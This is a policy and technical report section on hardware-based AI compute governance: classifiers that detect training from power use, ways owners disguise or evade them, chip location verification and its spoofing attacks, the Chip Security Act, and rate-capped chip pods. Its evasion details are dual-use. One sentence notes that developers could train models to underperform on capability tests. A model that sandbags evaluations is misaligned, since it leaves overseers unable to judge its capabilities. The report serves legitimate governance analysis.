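In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered a power meter for a whole facility. They had no recordings from a large data centre, so they simulated its power use and looked for the rhythm of training in five-minute windows.

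| Study | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 per cent of recordings correctly classed as training or not | 43 to 87 per cent of training caught when the evader had studied the classifier; at least 99.6 per cent for jobs spread over several GPUs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 per cent correctly classed as training, inference or non-AI | At least 99 per cent of training caught for three disguises; 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth |
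| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96 per cent of training caught, with 1 per cent false alarms | Best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of windows, but the detector caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day |

The results for disguised workloads are for disguises the classifier had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier on a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their weakest result to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that detects the dip in power during the optimiser update.

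In both studies on real GPUs, the hardest disguise to detect was inference mixed with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. This kind of fine-tuning is useful for adapting an existing model but is a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch. The strong results on multi-GPU jobs are therefore more relevant to frontier training, though the largest of those jobs used only eight GPUs.

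The test in the facility study detects a regular schedule rather than training itself. Some inference, such as a large batch of evaluations, can have a similar schedule and cause a false alarm. The test does not cover training that doesn't use regular, synchronised steps.

#### What a disguise costs

Disguising training generally means mixing it with other work, slowing it down or making its rhythm irregular, all of which waste resources. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. The most effective methods in the facility study did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each token. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, reaching the same quality took 93 to 267 per cent more compute. Nobody knows whether the increase would be the same for a frontier model.

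If it were, hiding the equivalent of a 10^26-operation run would take about 2 to 4 × 10^26 operations. Rahman and Tajdari consider disguise uneconomical at frontier scale. That may be true for a company with competitors, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept the cost. Disguises that add operations would at least use up an operation cap sooner.

#### When the owner can test the classifier

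A classifier inside a chip is easier to evade than one in a regulator's office. If the chip slows down whenever the classifier detects training, the owner learns the result immediately and can keep adjusting the job until it passes. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner who doesn't mind being caught trying could do this. Keeping the classifier's logic secret would make this harder, but they expect it to be difficult to keep the logic secret from a state, and some agreements would require it to be public.

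One proposal is to save usage logs and check them again with later, better classifiers. To avoid discovery, an owner would then have to fool every future version too. But this deters violations only if someone outside the chip can punish one found months later.

Scher and Thiergart also think that classifying workloads from power and similar measurements would probably be difficult against a state. They consider it more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples from the facility itself.

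False alarms are a problem for honest users. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of non-training recordings as training, using 30-second windows. At that rate, a chip doing permitted work all day would produce about 90 false alarms across 2,880 windows. The errors would probably cluster in certain jobs, so some users would see almost none while others could hardly work. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would help with scattered errors, but not with a job that consistently resembles training.

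A developer could clear up a false alarm by revealing the job, but that would defeat the aim of keeping the job private. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer instead reproduce the error with a different, harmless job and show the regulator that job.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference even when nobody is hiding anything, because the chips that generate the model's attempts at problems perform only forward passes. A classifier that labels their work as inference describes the operations correctly, but the work is part of training.

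Some chips may spend an entire training run only generating text. That text could go to a paying customer or to the chips that update the model, and the arithmetic would be the same.

This could hide most of a run from a rule that counted only training. With INTELLECT-2's four-to-one split between generation and updates, a run of 10^26 operations would appear as 2 × 10^25 operations of training and 8 × 10^25 of inference. Counting both would include the whole run, but a busy chatbot service could then reach the limit without training anything.

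A classifier has more evidence to use if the same chips generate attempts and perform updates. Rahman and Tajdari tested two similar cases: a model that learns while it serves users, and training mixed with 2 to 20 times as much inference. The classifier from the previous round caught only 48 to 57 per cent of this work, but 87 to 100 per cent after retraining on other disguises. An owner could avoid this kind of detection by keeping generation and updates on separate chips, as some developers already do for efficiency.

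Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor might recognise reinforcement learning by combining several kinds of measurement with details of the programs. They add that researchers still need to build the datasets and test the methods.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nvidia has sold chips that slowed one specific workload. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, which people also used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant repeating a fixed calculation as fast as possible in the hope of a reward.

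In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining rate by about half. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Reduces RTX 3060 ETH Performance By 50%, Intros Mining GPUs* (2021) reproduces the announcement. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* judged that detecting Ethereum was easy and that enforcing the limit would be the weak point.

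Nvidia accidentally undid the first version of the limit by releasing a driver without it. In May 2021, Nvidia's Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the company was extending the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate".

The new limit held for about three months before miners recovered much of the lost speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, a mining software company, reached 70 per cent of full performance in August 2021. In May 2022, less than a year after the relaunch, NiceHash announced full performance on most of the cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). A third version of the limit held miners to about half speed on two later cards until NiceHash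 raised their speed to 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The delay may still have been useful. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* noted that by the time of the full unlock, the supply and prices of graphics cards were the best they had been for months. Other causes could also explain that improvement.

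#### What carries over to AI

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because every miner had to perform the same public calculation exactly, or the network would reject the result. But AI developers can change a model's design, its number format or the order of the calculations and still get a useful model, so a classifier that detects AI training has to cover a much wider range of programs.

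Enforcement could be stronger on AI chips than it was on Nvidia's gaming cards. Nvidia sold those cards to the public and at first relied on driver software to limit mining, whereas a data-centre chip could combine protected firmware with a tamper-resistant enclosure. Large training runs also require many chips to work together, while a miner could profit from a single unlocked card. But one software bypass would still work on every similar chip.

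The limit on Ethereum mining also applied regardless of purpose. It would have slowed a student mining Ethereum to learn how it worked as much as someone mining with a warehouse full of cards. The announced restriction did not cover other cryptocurrencies, even though people who bought cards to mine those also left fewer for gamers.

### Declaring the computation

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare what they are computing, so that the chip doesn't have to infer it. The declaration is a computation graph, which lists the operations and shows which results feed into which. A developer can declare the whole graph before the job starts or add each operation as the chip performs it. Declaring the whole graph in advance suits a fixed sequence of steps, but not a mixture of experts, where the router's choice of expert depends on the input.

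The declaration is only the owner's word until the chip checks it. As the section on counting operations mentioned, a guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which means repeating about 0.5 per cent of the work. If it picks operations at random and the owner has misdescribed m of them, the chance of catching at least one is

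1 − (1 − 1/192)^m

The chance of detection is about 41 per cent for 100 false descriptions and more than 99 per cent for 1,000. A large training run involves far more operations than that, so an owner could not misdescribe much of it without being caught. But the checks need careful timing, and they become difficult if the result depends on anything inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor cannot read.

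A verified graph is much better evidence of training than a power reading, because it can show errors passing back through the network and changing the weights. The rule would still need a careful definition of "weights", because a chip that serves a chatbot also stores data that change during a conversation. A developer could also send the gradients to an ordinary computer, update the weights there and load them back as if they were a new model. Enforcing the rule would then require recognising the backward pass from its multiplications alone.

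Even a perfect graph leaves out the purpose, since the hospital and the arms manufacturer in the earlier example would declare the same one.

#### What Rice's theorem rules out

A chip might instead examine each program before running it and block those that would train a model. Rice's theorem limits how well this can work. It concerns what programs do, regardless of how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

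Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program will ever produce a trained model. Given any other program, P, we could write a new one that first runs P and then trains a small model. The new program would produce a model only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

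The theorem applies to unrestricted programs examined in advance by a checker that must never be wrong. A designer can relax any of these conditions:

- The chip could accept only programs with a fixed list of steps, which it can read from beginning to end.
- It could reject every program it can't analyse, and so block some harmless ones.
- It could log the operations as it performs them.

Logging avoids the theorem because it involves no prediction. If a program can take either of two paths depending on its data, the log records the one it took. The chip can detect training only after the job has started, but that is soon enough to stop a run that would last for months. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how much the theorem matters for AI workloads in practice, since these mostly consist of a few simple operations on large blocks of numbers.

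A chip can't determine a workload's purpose because purpose isn't part of a program's behaviour. Two people can run the same program on the same data for different reasons. Rice's theorem is about program behaviour, so it doesn't explain this limit.

### Restricting what the chip will run

Petrie and Aarne also consider letting developers use the chip only through a limited programming interface. The interface could leave out functions that a forbidden job needs, or require developers to enter facts such as the model's size, which the chip could check against a limit. This would cause fewer false alarms because the chip would not have to infer what a job was. However, existing tools such as PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, were not designed for this role, so they could contain security flaws.

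A developer could still train a model on a chip whose interface has no "train" function. A backward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, so the developer could build one from functions meant for inference. To prevent that, the interface would have to offer only large, ready-made steps, such as running a complete model on a piece of text. Researchers who wanted to try a new kind of model would then need different chips.

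The strictest version is a built-in list of approved programs. The maker stores a hash of each program, and the chip refuses to run any program whose hash is not on the list. The chip can enforce this rule entirely on its own, without judging what kind of job it is running.

The strength of an allowlist depends on what each hash covers. If the hash covers only the code, an approved program that multiplies any matrices it receives could still carry out training, with the host computer directing each step. If the hash also covers the weights, the chip can run only those exact models and cannot train others. The chip then becomes less useful as new models come out, unless someone can add them to the list with signed updates, which are outside information.

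Scher and Thiergart list a related idea, inference-only chips, among the mechanisms whose development would have to start early. Either kind of chip could prevent its owner from training a model on it. The owner could still use the chip to generate text for training a model elsewhere, and the chip would run an approved model equally well for a hospital or an army.

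## Why a chip cannot establish its own location

Some rules that governments want concern a chip's location, regardless of what it computes. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip would be worth much less if it didn't work there. Its maker could easily build in a map of the permitted countries, but the chip would also need its current position, which it can't measure by itself.

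### Nothing inside the chip depends on the country

Suppose an owner can install a server in either Singapore or Shenzhen, and would give it the same programs, data and cooling in both. Silicon works the same way in both cities. The mains supply differs between some countries, but the server converts it to low-voltage direct current before it reaches the chip. Every counter and thermometer on the chip would therefore give the same readings in either city, so a rule that relied only on information inside the chip could not stop it in Shenzhen without also stopping it in Singapore.

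Extra sensors would help only a little. Gravity is about 0.5 per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a sensitive enough instrument could estimate the chip's latitude. But Shenzhen and Honolulu are at almost the same latitude, and moving a few hundred metres uphill changes gravity as much as moving from one city's latitude to the other's. The Earth's magnetic field also varies from place to place, but an owner can alter the field around a chip with a magnet.

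#### Satellite signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A chip in a metal rack would need an antenna on the roof, and the owner controls both the antenna and the cable. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, so a small transmitter can imitate them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest services that are harder to imitate, such as the authenticated signals of Galileo, Europe's satellite system.

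Authentication shows that a satellite sent the signal but not where the chip received it. An owner could put the antenna in Singapore and forward the signals to a chip in Shenzhen. All the satellites' signals would then arrive late by the same amount. A receiver normally corrects for a shared delay as an error in its own clock, so it would calculate the antenna's position in Singapore.

O'Gara and colleagues mention a secure clock beside the chip as a defence against replayed signals, since it could expose the delay. But 2,600 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen, delays a signal by only about 13 milliseconds. A quartz clock with an error of one part in a million drifts by that much in under four hours. A small atomic clock would drift far less but cost more.

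#### Motion sensors

Submarines and aircraft can track their position without outside signals by measuring every acceleration and turn since a known starting point. A chip could in principle do the same from the factory onwards. The difficulty is that small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error of b, and nothing corrects it, the calculated position after a time t is wrong by

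½ × b × t²

An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a cheap sensor, puts the calculated position off by 65 kilometres after an hour. Aircraft systems typically drift by only about a nautical mile an hour. Even at that rate, the error could exceed 900 kilometres after three weeks on a container ship.

The sensors also need power throughout the journey. If the battery runs out, the chip loses its position, and someone has to supply its current location before tracking can resume. A cheaper sensor could lock the chip whenever someone moves it. That might work after installation, but the chip would still need a signed message confirming that it was installed in a permitted place.

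#### Network addresses

Websites often guess a visitor's country from an internet address. Internet providers assign these addresses, and an owner can make a chip appear to be in Singapore by renting a server there and passing all of the chip's traffic through it. O'Gara and colleagues would use records of network routes and information from providers only to supplement other methods, because they are not sufficient alone.

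### Timing a signed reply

The most promising way to locate a chip depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and reads the round-trip time, t.
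4. It checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
5. It calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the chip is at a distance d, the signals have to cover at least 2d in the time t. They cannot travel faster than the speed of light, c, so 2d is at most c × t. This gives

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, because a round trip between the two cities takes at least 17 milliseconds.

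The measured round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the upper bound on the chip's distance, which remains true but becomes less useful.

#### Which speed to assume

A 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres whatever equipment the owner uses, because no signal can travel faster than light. If the whole path were optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the limit would be 1,000 kilometres. That tighter limit is unreliable because an owner could build a radio link, which carries signals through air at almost the full speed of light.

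Real internet traffic is slower than either figure suggests because cables take indirect routes and data waits at busy junctions. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that allow for this, using either a fixed ratio of delay to distance or formulas fitted to local conditions. The resulting estimates are tighter than the physical bound but easier to manipulate. An owner who rents a private fibre line avoids the usual detours, so the chip appears nearer to the landmark than it is.

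#### Farther but not nearer

An owner can always make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. An extra 10 milliseconds would widen the circle in the example from 1,500 to 3,000 kilometres. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can deal with this by treating any chip that could be in a forbidden country as if it were there. The owner then has no reason to delay the reply.

Honest owners also face delays, for instance from congestion. But delays can only lengthen the round trip, so one fast reply is enough, and the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest result.

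To reply faster than the physical bound allows, the owner would have to send a reply before the chip had received the challenge. The owner can't prepare that reply in advance because nobody can predict the random number, and can't sign it without the chip's key.

The bound therefore applies to the key, which might not be where the computing happens. If an owner extracts the key, another device near the landmark can use it to answer while the chip works in another country. If the key is in a separate security module, the owner doesn't need to extract it and can leave the module in Singapore while shipping the accelerator elsewhere. To prevent this, the maker has to put the key inside the accelerator, where removing it would destroy the chip.

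An attacker might also target the landmark by tampering with its clock or flooding it with traffic so that it can't run the test. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks. Each one places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. They also cite a method that still works if an attacker controls some of the landmarks.

### Reversing the question

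In the procedure above, the landmark's operator learns which chip replied and roughly where it is. Repeated over every chip, this would create the kind of central register that on-chip enforcement was supposed to avoid. O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip might instead determine its own location and restrict itself. One way to do this is to have the chip ask the question:

1. The chip generates a random number, sends it to the landmark and starts its own timer.
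2. The landmark signs the number, together with its own location, and returns it.
3. The chip stops the timer and checks the signature against a public key that its maker built in.
4. If the resulting circle lies entirely inside the permitted region, the chip continues to work for a set period.

The landmark treats every request the same way, so it doesn't need to learn which chip sent it. (It does receive a network address, but an owner can hide that by collecting requests from many chips and forwarding them, at the cost of a slight delay.)

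| | Landmark asks | Chip asks |
|---|---|---|
| What the landmark learns | The chip's identity and greatest possible distance | That some device sent a random number |
| Clock that has to be accurate | The landmark's | The chip's |
| Key that has to stay secret | The chip's | The landmark's |
| Effect of a stolen key | One chip can appear to be somewhere else | Any chip can appear to be close to that landmark |

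The gain in privacy makes the system easier to cheat. An owner with a copy of the landmark's key could answer from a computer in the same room as the chips, and every chip that trusted the landmark would accept the reply. An owner could also slow the chip's clock. At half speed, the chip would measure a 20-millisecond round trip as 10 milliseconds. To prevent this, the chip would need a protected timer whose rate doesn't change with the processor's speed, though the timer only has to be accurate for the few milliseconds of each test.

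#### A rule based on location

Both versions depend on outside information, which the owner can block. The rule therefore has to work as a permission, like an offline licence, and let the chip run only if it has recently passed a test near an approved landmark.

It matters how recently the chip passed a location test, because an owner could pass the test in Singapore and then fly the chip to another country. If each test allowed seven days of powered time, a smuggled chip would stop working after at most seven days of running. Counting only powered time is enough because a chip does no forbidden work while it is switched off.

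This dependence creates problems for honest users. A chip would stop working if the landmark closed, or if the internet connection failed for longer than the permitted period. Data centres kept off outside networks for security could not use the scheme.

It also requires a landmark in the right place. For a data centre 100 kilometres from a forbidden border, even a landmark next door would need to receive the chip's reply within about 0.67 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it. A landmark farther from the border could allow more time, but its signals would also have to travel farther. The landmark can't be a box in the owner's building, since an owner who moved the chips could move the box too. For sites near borders, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellites as a more accurate supplement.

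### What position alone can prove

The timing methods all rely on a secret key. In *Position Based Cryptography* (2009), Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that if a device has no such key or any other credential besides its position, colluding attackers can defeat any protocol for proving that position that doesn't use quantum effects.

The attack is easiest to follow along a straight line. Suppose two landmarks are 2,000 kilometres apart, and a device reports that it is halfway between them. The landmarks each send half of a challenge at the same moment. A device that is really at the midpoint receives both halves after 3.3 milliseconds, combines them and replies, and both landmarks receive the answer 6.7 milliseconds after they sent the challenge.

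The attackers put one device on each side of the midpoint, 500 kilometres from the nearest landmark, and nothing at the midpoint itself. Each device receives the nearby landmark's half after 1.7 milliseconds, keeps a copy and sends another to the other device. After 5 milliseconds, both devices have both halves. Each calculates the answer and sends it to the nearby landmark, where it arrives after 6.7 milliseconds, exactly on time.

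More complicated questions do not help, because the attackers can perform any calculation that the honest device can. Chandran and colleagues found that a protocol can still be secure if the landmarks send a very large burst of random data and the attackers can store only part of it as it passes. That assumption is unlikely to hold for the owner of a data centre, who has a great deal of storage.

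The theorem doesn't apply to a chip with a protected key, because the two devices can't sign the challenge themselves. They can still share it, but they have to pass it to the real chip and wait for the answer, which can only add time. The result isn't a proof from physics alone, however. The speed of light shows only that the key is nearby, and concluding that the chip is there too depends on the security of the hardware.

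### Finding smuggled chips

Regulators currently want location checks mainly to decide which chips to investigate. This is easier than stopping a chip automatically, because a false alarm wastes an investigator's time but doesn't shut down a data centre.

Export paperwork does not reliably show where chips end up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

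#### CSET's comparison

The October 2026 interview was about a study of location checks by Feldgoise and two colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

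Only physical inspections and timing a chip's replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. GPS and estimates from network connections failed on security. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also favours timing over GPS. It finds that timing is much less precise but harder to falsify, and still precise enough for export controls.

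The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. The result therefore does not depend on any one assumption within the ranges they tried, but it comes from a model of a system that nobody has run on a large scale against smugglers. They describe the limitations of timing as serious, recommend inspections as a supplement, and say that the deterrent effect is unknowable.

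CSET estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to identify the country but not the building.

Even an exact position would not reveal who was using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might provide cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. A customer in China can rent the GPU over the internet without moving it.

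### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require makers to add location-verification technology to a chip before exporting it. Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broader. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to require and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose it on exported chips.

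The requirement could therefore be met without any change to the chip. The passage that Rehman quotes requires only a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted a chip, not that the chip stop working in the wrong country. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. That draft also left open what would happen if an owner falsified the signals or broke into the secure hardware.

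Rehman objects that a regulator might announce periodic audits in advance, giving a smuggler time to move incriminating equipment. This is a reasonable worry, but the regulator could fix it by choosing the dates at random.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

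A senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which addresses rentals that location checks miss. When the article was published, the House had not yet voted but could do so within days.

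### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its chips are. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their GPUs across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether the chips are at authorised sites.

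On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool a requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States, as part of a wider expansion of its export-control compliance. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. Nvidia did not announce a start date or what would happen to a company that refused.

Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips cited earlier, although that figure includes other makers' chips. Nvidia supports the tool's signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and the rest of its generation.

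Fleet Intelligence also depends on cooperation. A smuggler will not install it, so its main use is to show which chips are still with the companies that bought them. Missing reports could then suggest where to look for smuggled chips. According to Voltgrid News, a well-resourced adversary might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the group, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that the company had privately said otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes his account of Nvidia's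 reaction in technical discussions: "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Other evidence supports Foster on the basic technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100s. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two sources who said Google already tracks the location of its AI chips. But Google owns those chips and the buildings they are in, so its system doesn't have to withstand a hostile owner.

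The trade associations want proof that the technology works on a global scale before a law requires it. The Action Fund replies that nobody can supply that proof while the industry opposes deployment. The associations are right that the method is untested against determined smugglers. This lack of testing is a good reason not to shut down a data centre automatically when a location check fails, but a weak reason to refuse checks that investigators would use only to decide where to look.

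Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips enforced such a rule with offline licences, a regulator could stop renewing a chip's licence once its registered owner could no longer present the chip. The regulator would not first have to find out where it had gone.

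## Approximating a training-compute threshold with local rules

Laws on frontier AI set their thresholds in total training operations. No local rule can reproduce such a total, but several together can set a firm upper limit on part of the total. How useful that limit is depends on how far it is from the legal threshold and on the threshold's purpose.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that this figure was still in the law on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes compute used for anything meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

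California's SB 53 is the first US state law specifically about frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its training-compute threshold is 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The text does not mention synthetic data.

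New York's RAISE Act also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In mid-2025 the bill had a dollar threshold as well (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Of the three, the EU gives the most detail on how to calculate the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use the hardware formula from the first section, C = n × r × u × t. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24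 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

The busy-cycle counter described earlier was typically within about 5 per cent, so precision is not the main obstacle to using a chip's own count. It is harder to decide which operations belong to the model:

| Computation | Does it count under the EU guidelines? | Would a chip's own counter include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, for that chip's share |
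| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes | Only if that chip generated them |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | No | Yes, if that chip generated it |
| Earlier training of models whose weights the developer merges | Yes | Only if that chip did the training |
| Training a model for the new one to imitate (distillation) | No | Yes, if that chip did the training |
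| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Yes |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Yes |

A counter's total can therefore be too high or too low. The guidelines also have some odd effects. In the earlier example of 20 separately trained experts, the experts' training would all count if the developer merged their weights into one model, but none of it would count if the developer trained a new model to imitate the experts.

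The legal total also depends on who modifies the model after pretraining. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to it as part of the same model, but has separate rules for changes by another company. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that such changes can make the second company responsible for the model it produces. The chip performs the same fine-tuning in either case, so it can't determine from the computation which rules apply.

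### Crossing the threshold brings duties

These laws all allow training above their thresholds, but they impose extra duties on developers that do so. A chip can perform almost none of those duties.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts, and the duty to notify can begin before any chip performs an operation. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

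The EU also lets a developer whose model exceeds the threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

In California, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. By default, they send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. New York will allow 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers.

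A chip could help with a few of these tasks. Its counter could warn a developer that a notification is due. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require automated evaluations at regular intervals during a large run, and block further training if the developer skipped one or the model exceeded a set level of capability. They add that it is very difficult to prevent developers from training a model to underperform on such tests. The tests would also need updating as models changed, which would require outside information.

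Without such help, a chip can only slow down or stop. If it stopped at 10^26 operations, it would turn a reporting threshold into a ban and halt a developer that had met every legal duty. Local rules therefore suit the laws now in force less well than they would suit a treaty that prohibits large runs, such as the "pause button" Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

### The closest local rule

Four rules from earlier sections can work together without outside information:

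1. The maker joins n chips into a fixed set, or pod.
2. The pod can send data out only at a slow, fixed rate.
3. Each chip can perform at most R operations per second, in any number format.
4. After a session of at most T seconds, all the chips stop together, erase their memory and start again.

At the start of a session, the pod's memory is empty. During the session, each chip performs at most R × T operations. For the whole pod, the number of operations C is therefore limited to

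C ≤ n × R × T

R replaces r × u, the peak rate multiplied by utilisation, in the first section's formula, so the bound for one session is n × R × t. The cap removes the need to know the utilisation. Without a cap, a designer would have to assume that every chip ran at full speed in its fastest number format.

Suppose a pod has 64 chips, each limited to 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in 16-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation. A session lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The pod can then perform at most

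64 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

An owner would need about 500 sessions to reach 10^26 operations. That could mean running 500 pods (32,000 chips) for 90 days or one pod for 124 years. Reaching the European threshold would take about 50 sessions.

If these were H100s without the rate cap, the pod could in theory perform almost 10^24 operations per session in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 100 sessions would be enough.

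#### Conditions for the bound

The bound is simple arithmetic, but it holds only if the hardware meets several conditions:

- **Every chip is intact.** One altered chip could carry data around the pod's outgoing limit.
- **The cap covers all the arithmetic.** It must include integer operations and the chip's general-purpose cores.
- **The whole pod resets at once.** If half the chips reset on the first of the month and the rest on the fifteenth, each half could keep a copy of the model while the other half was blank. The training run would then never lose its progress. A shared reset signal inside the pod's enclosure would prevent this.
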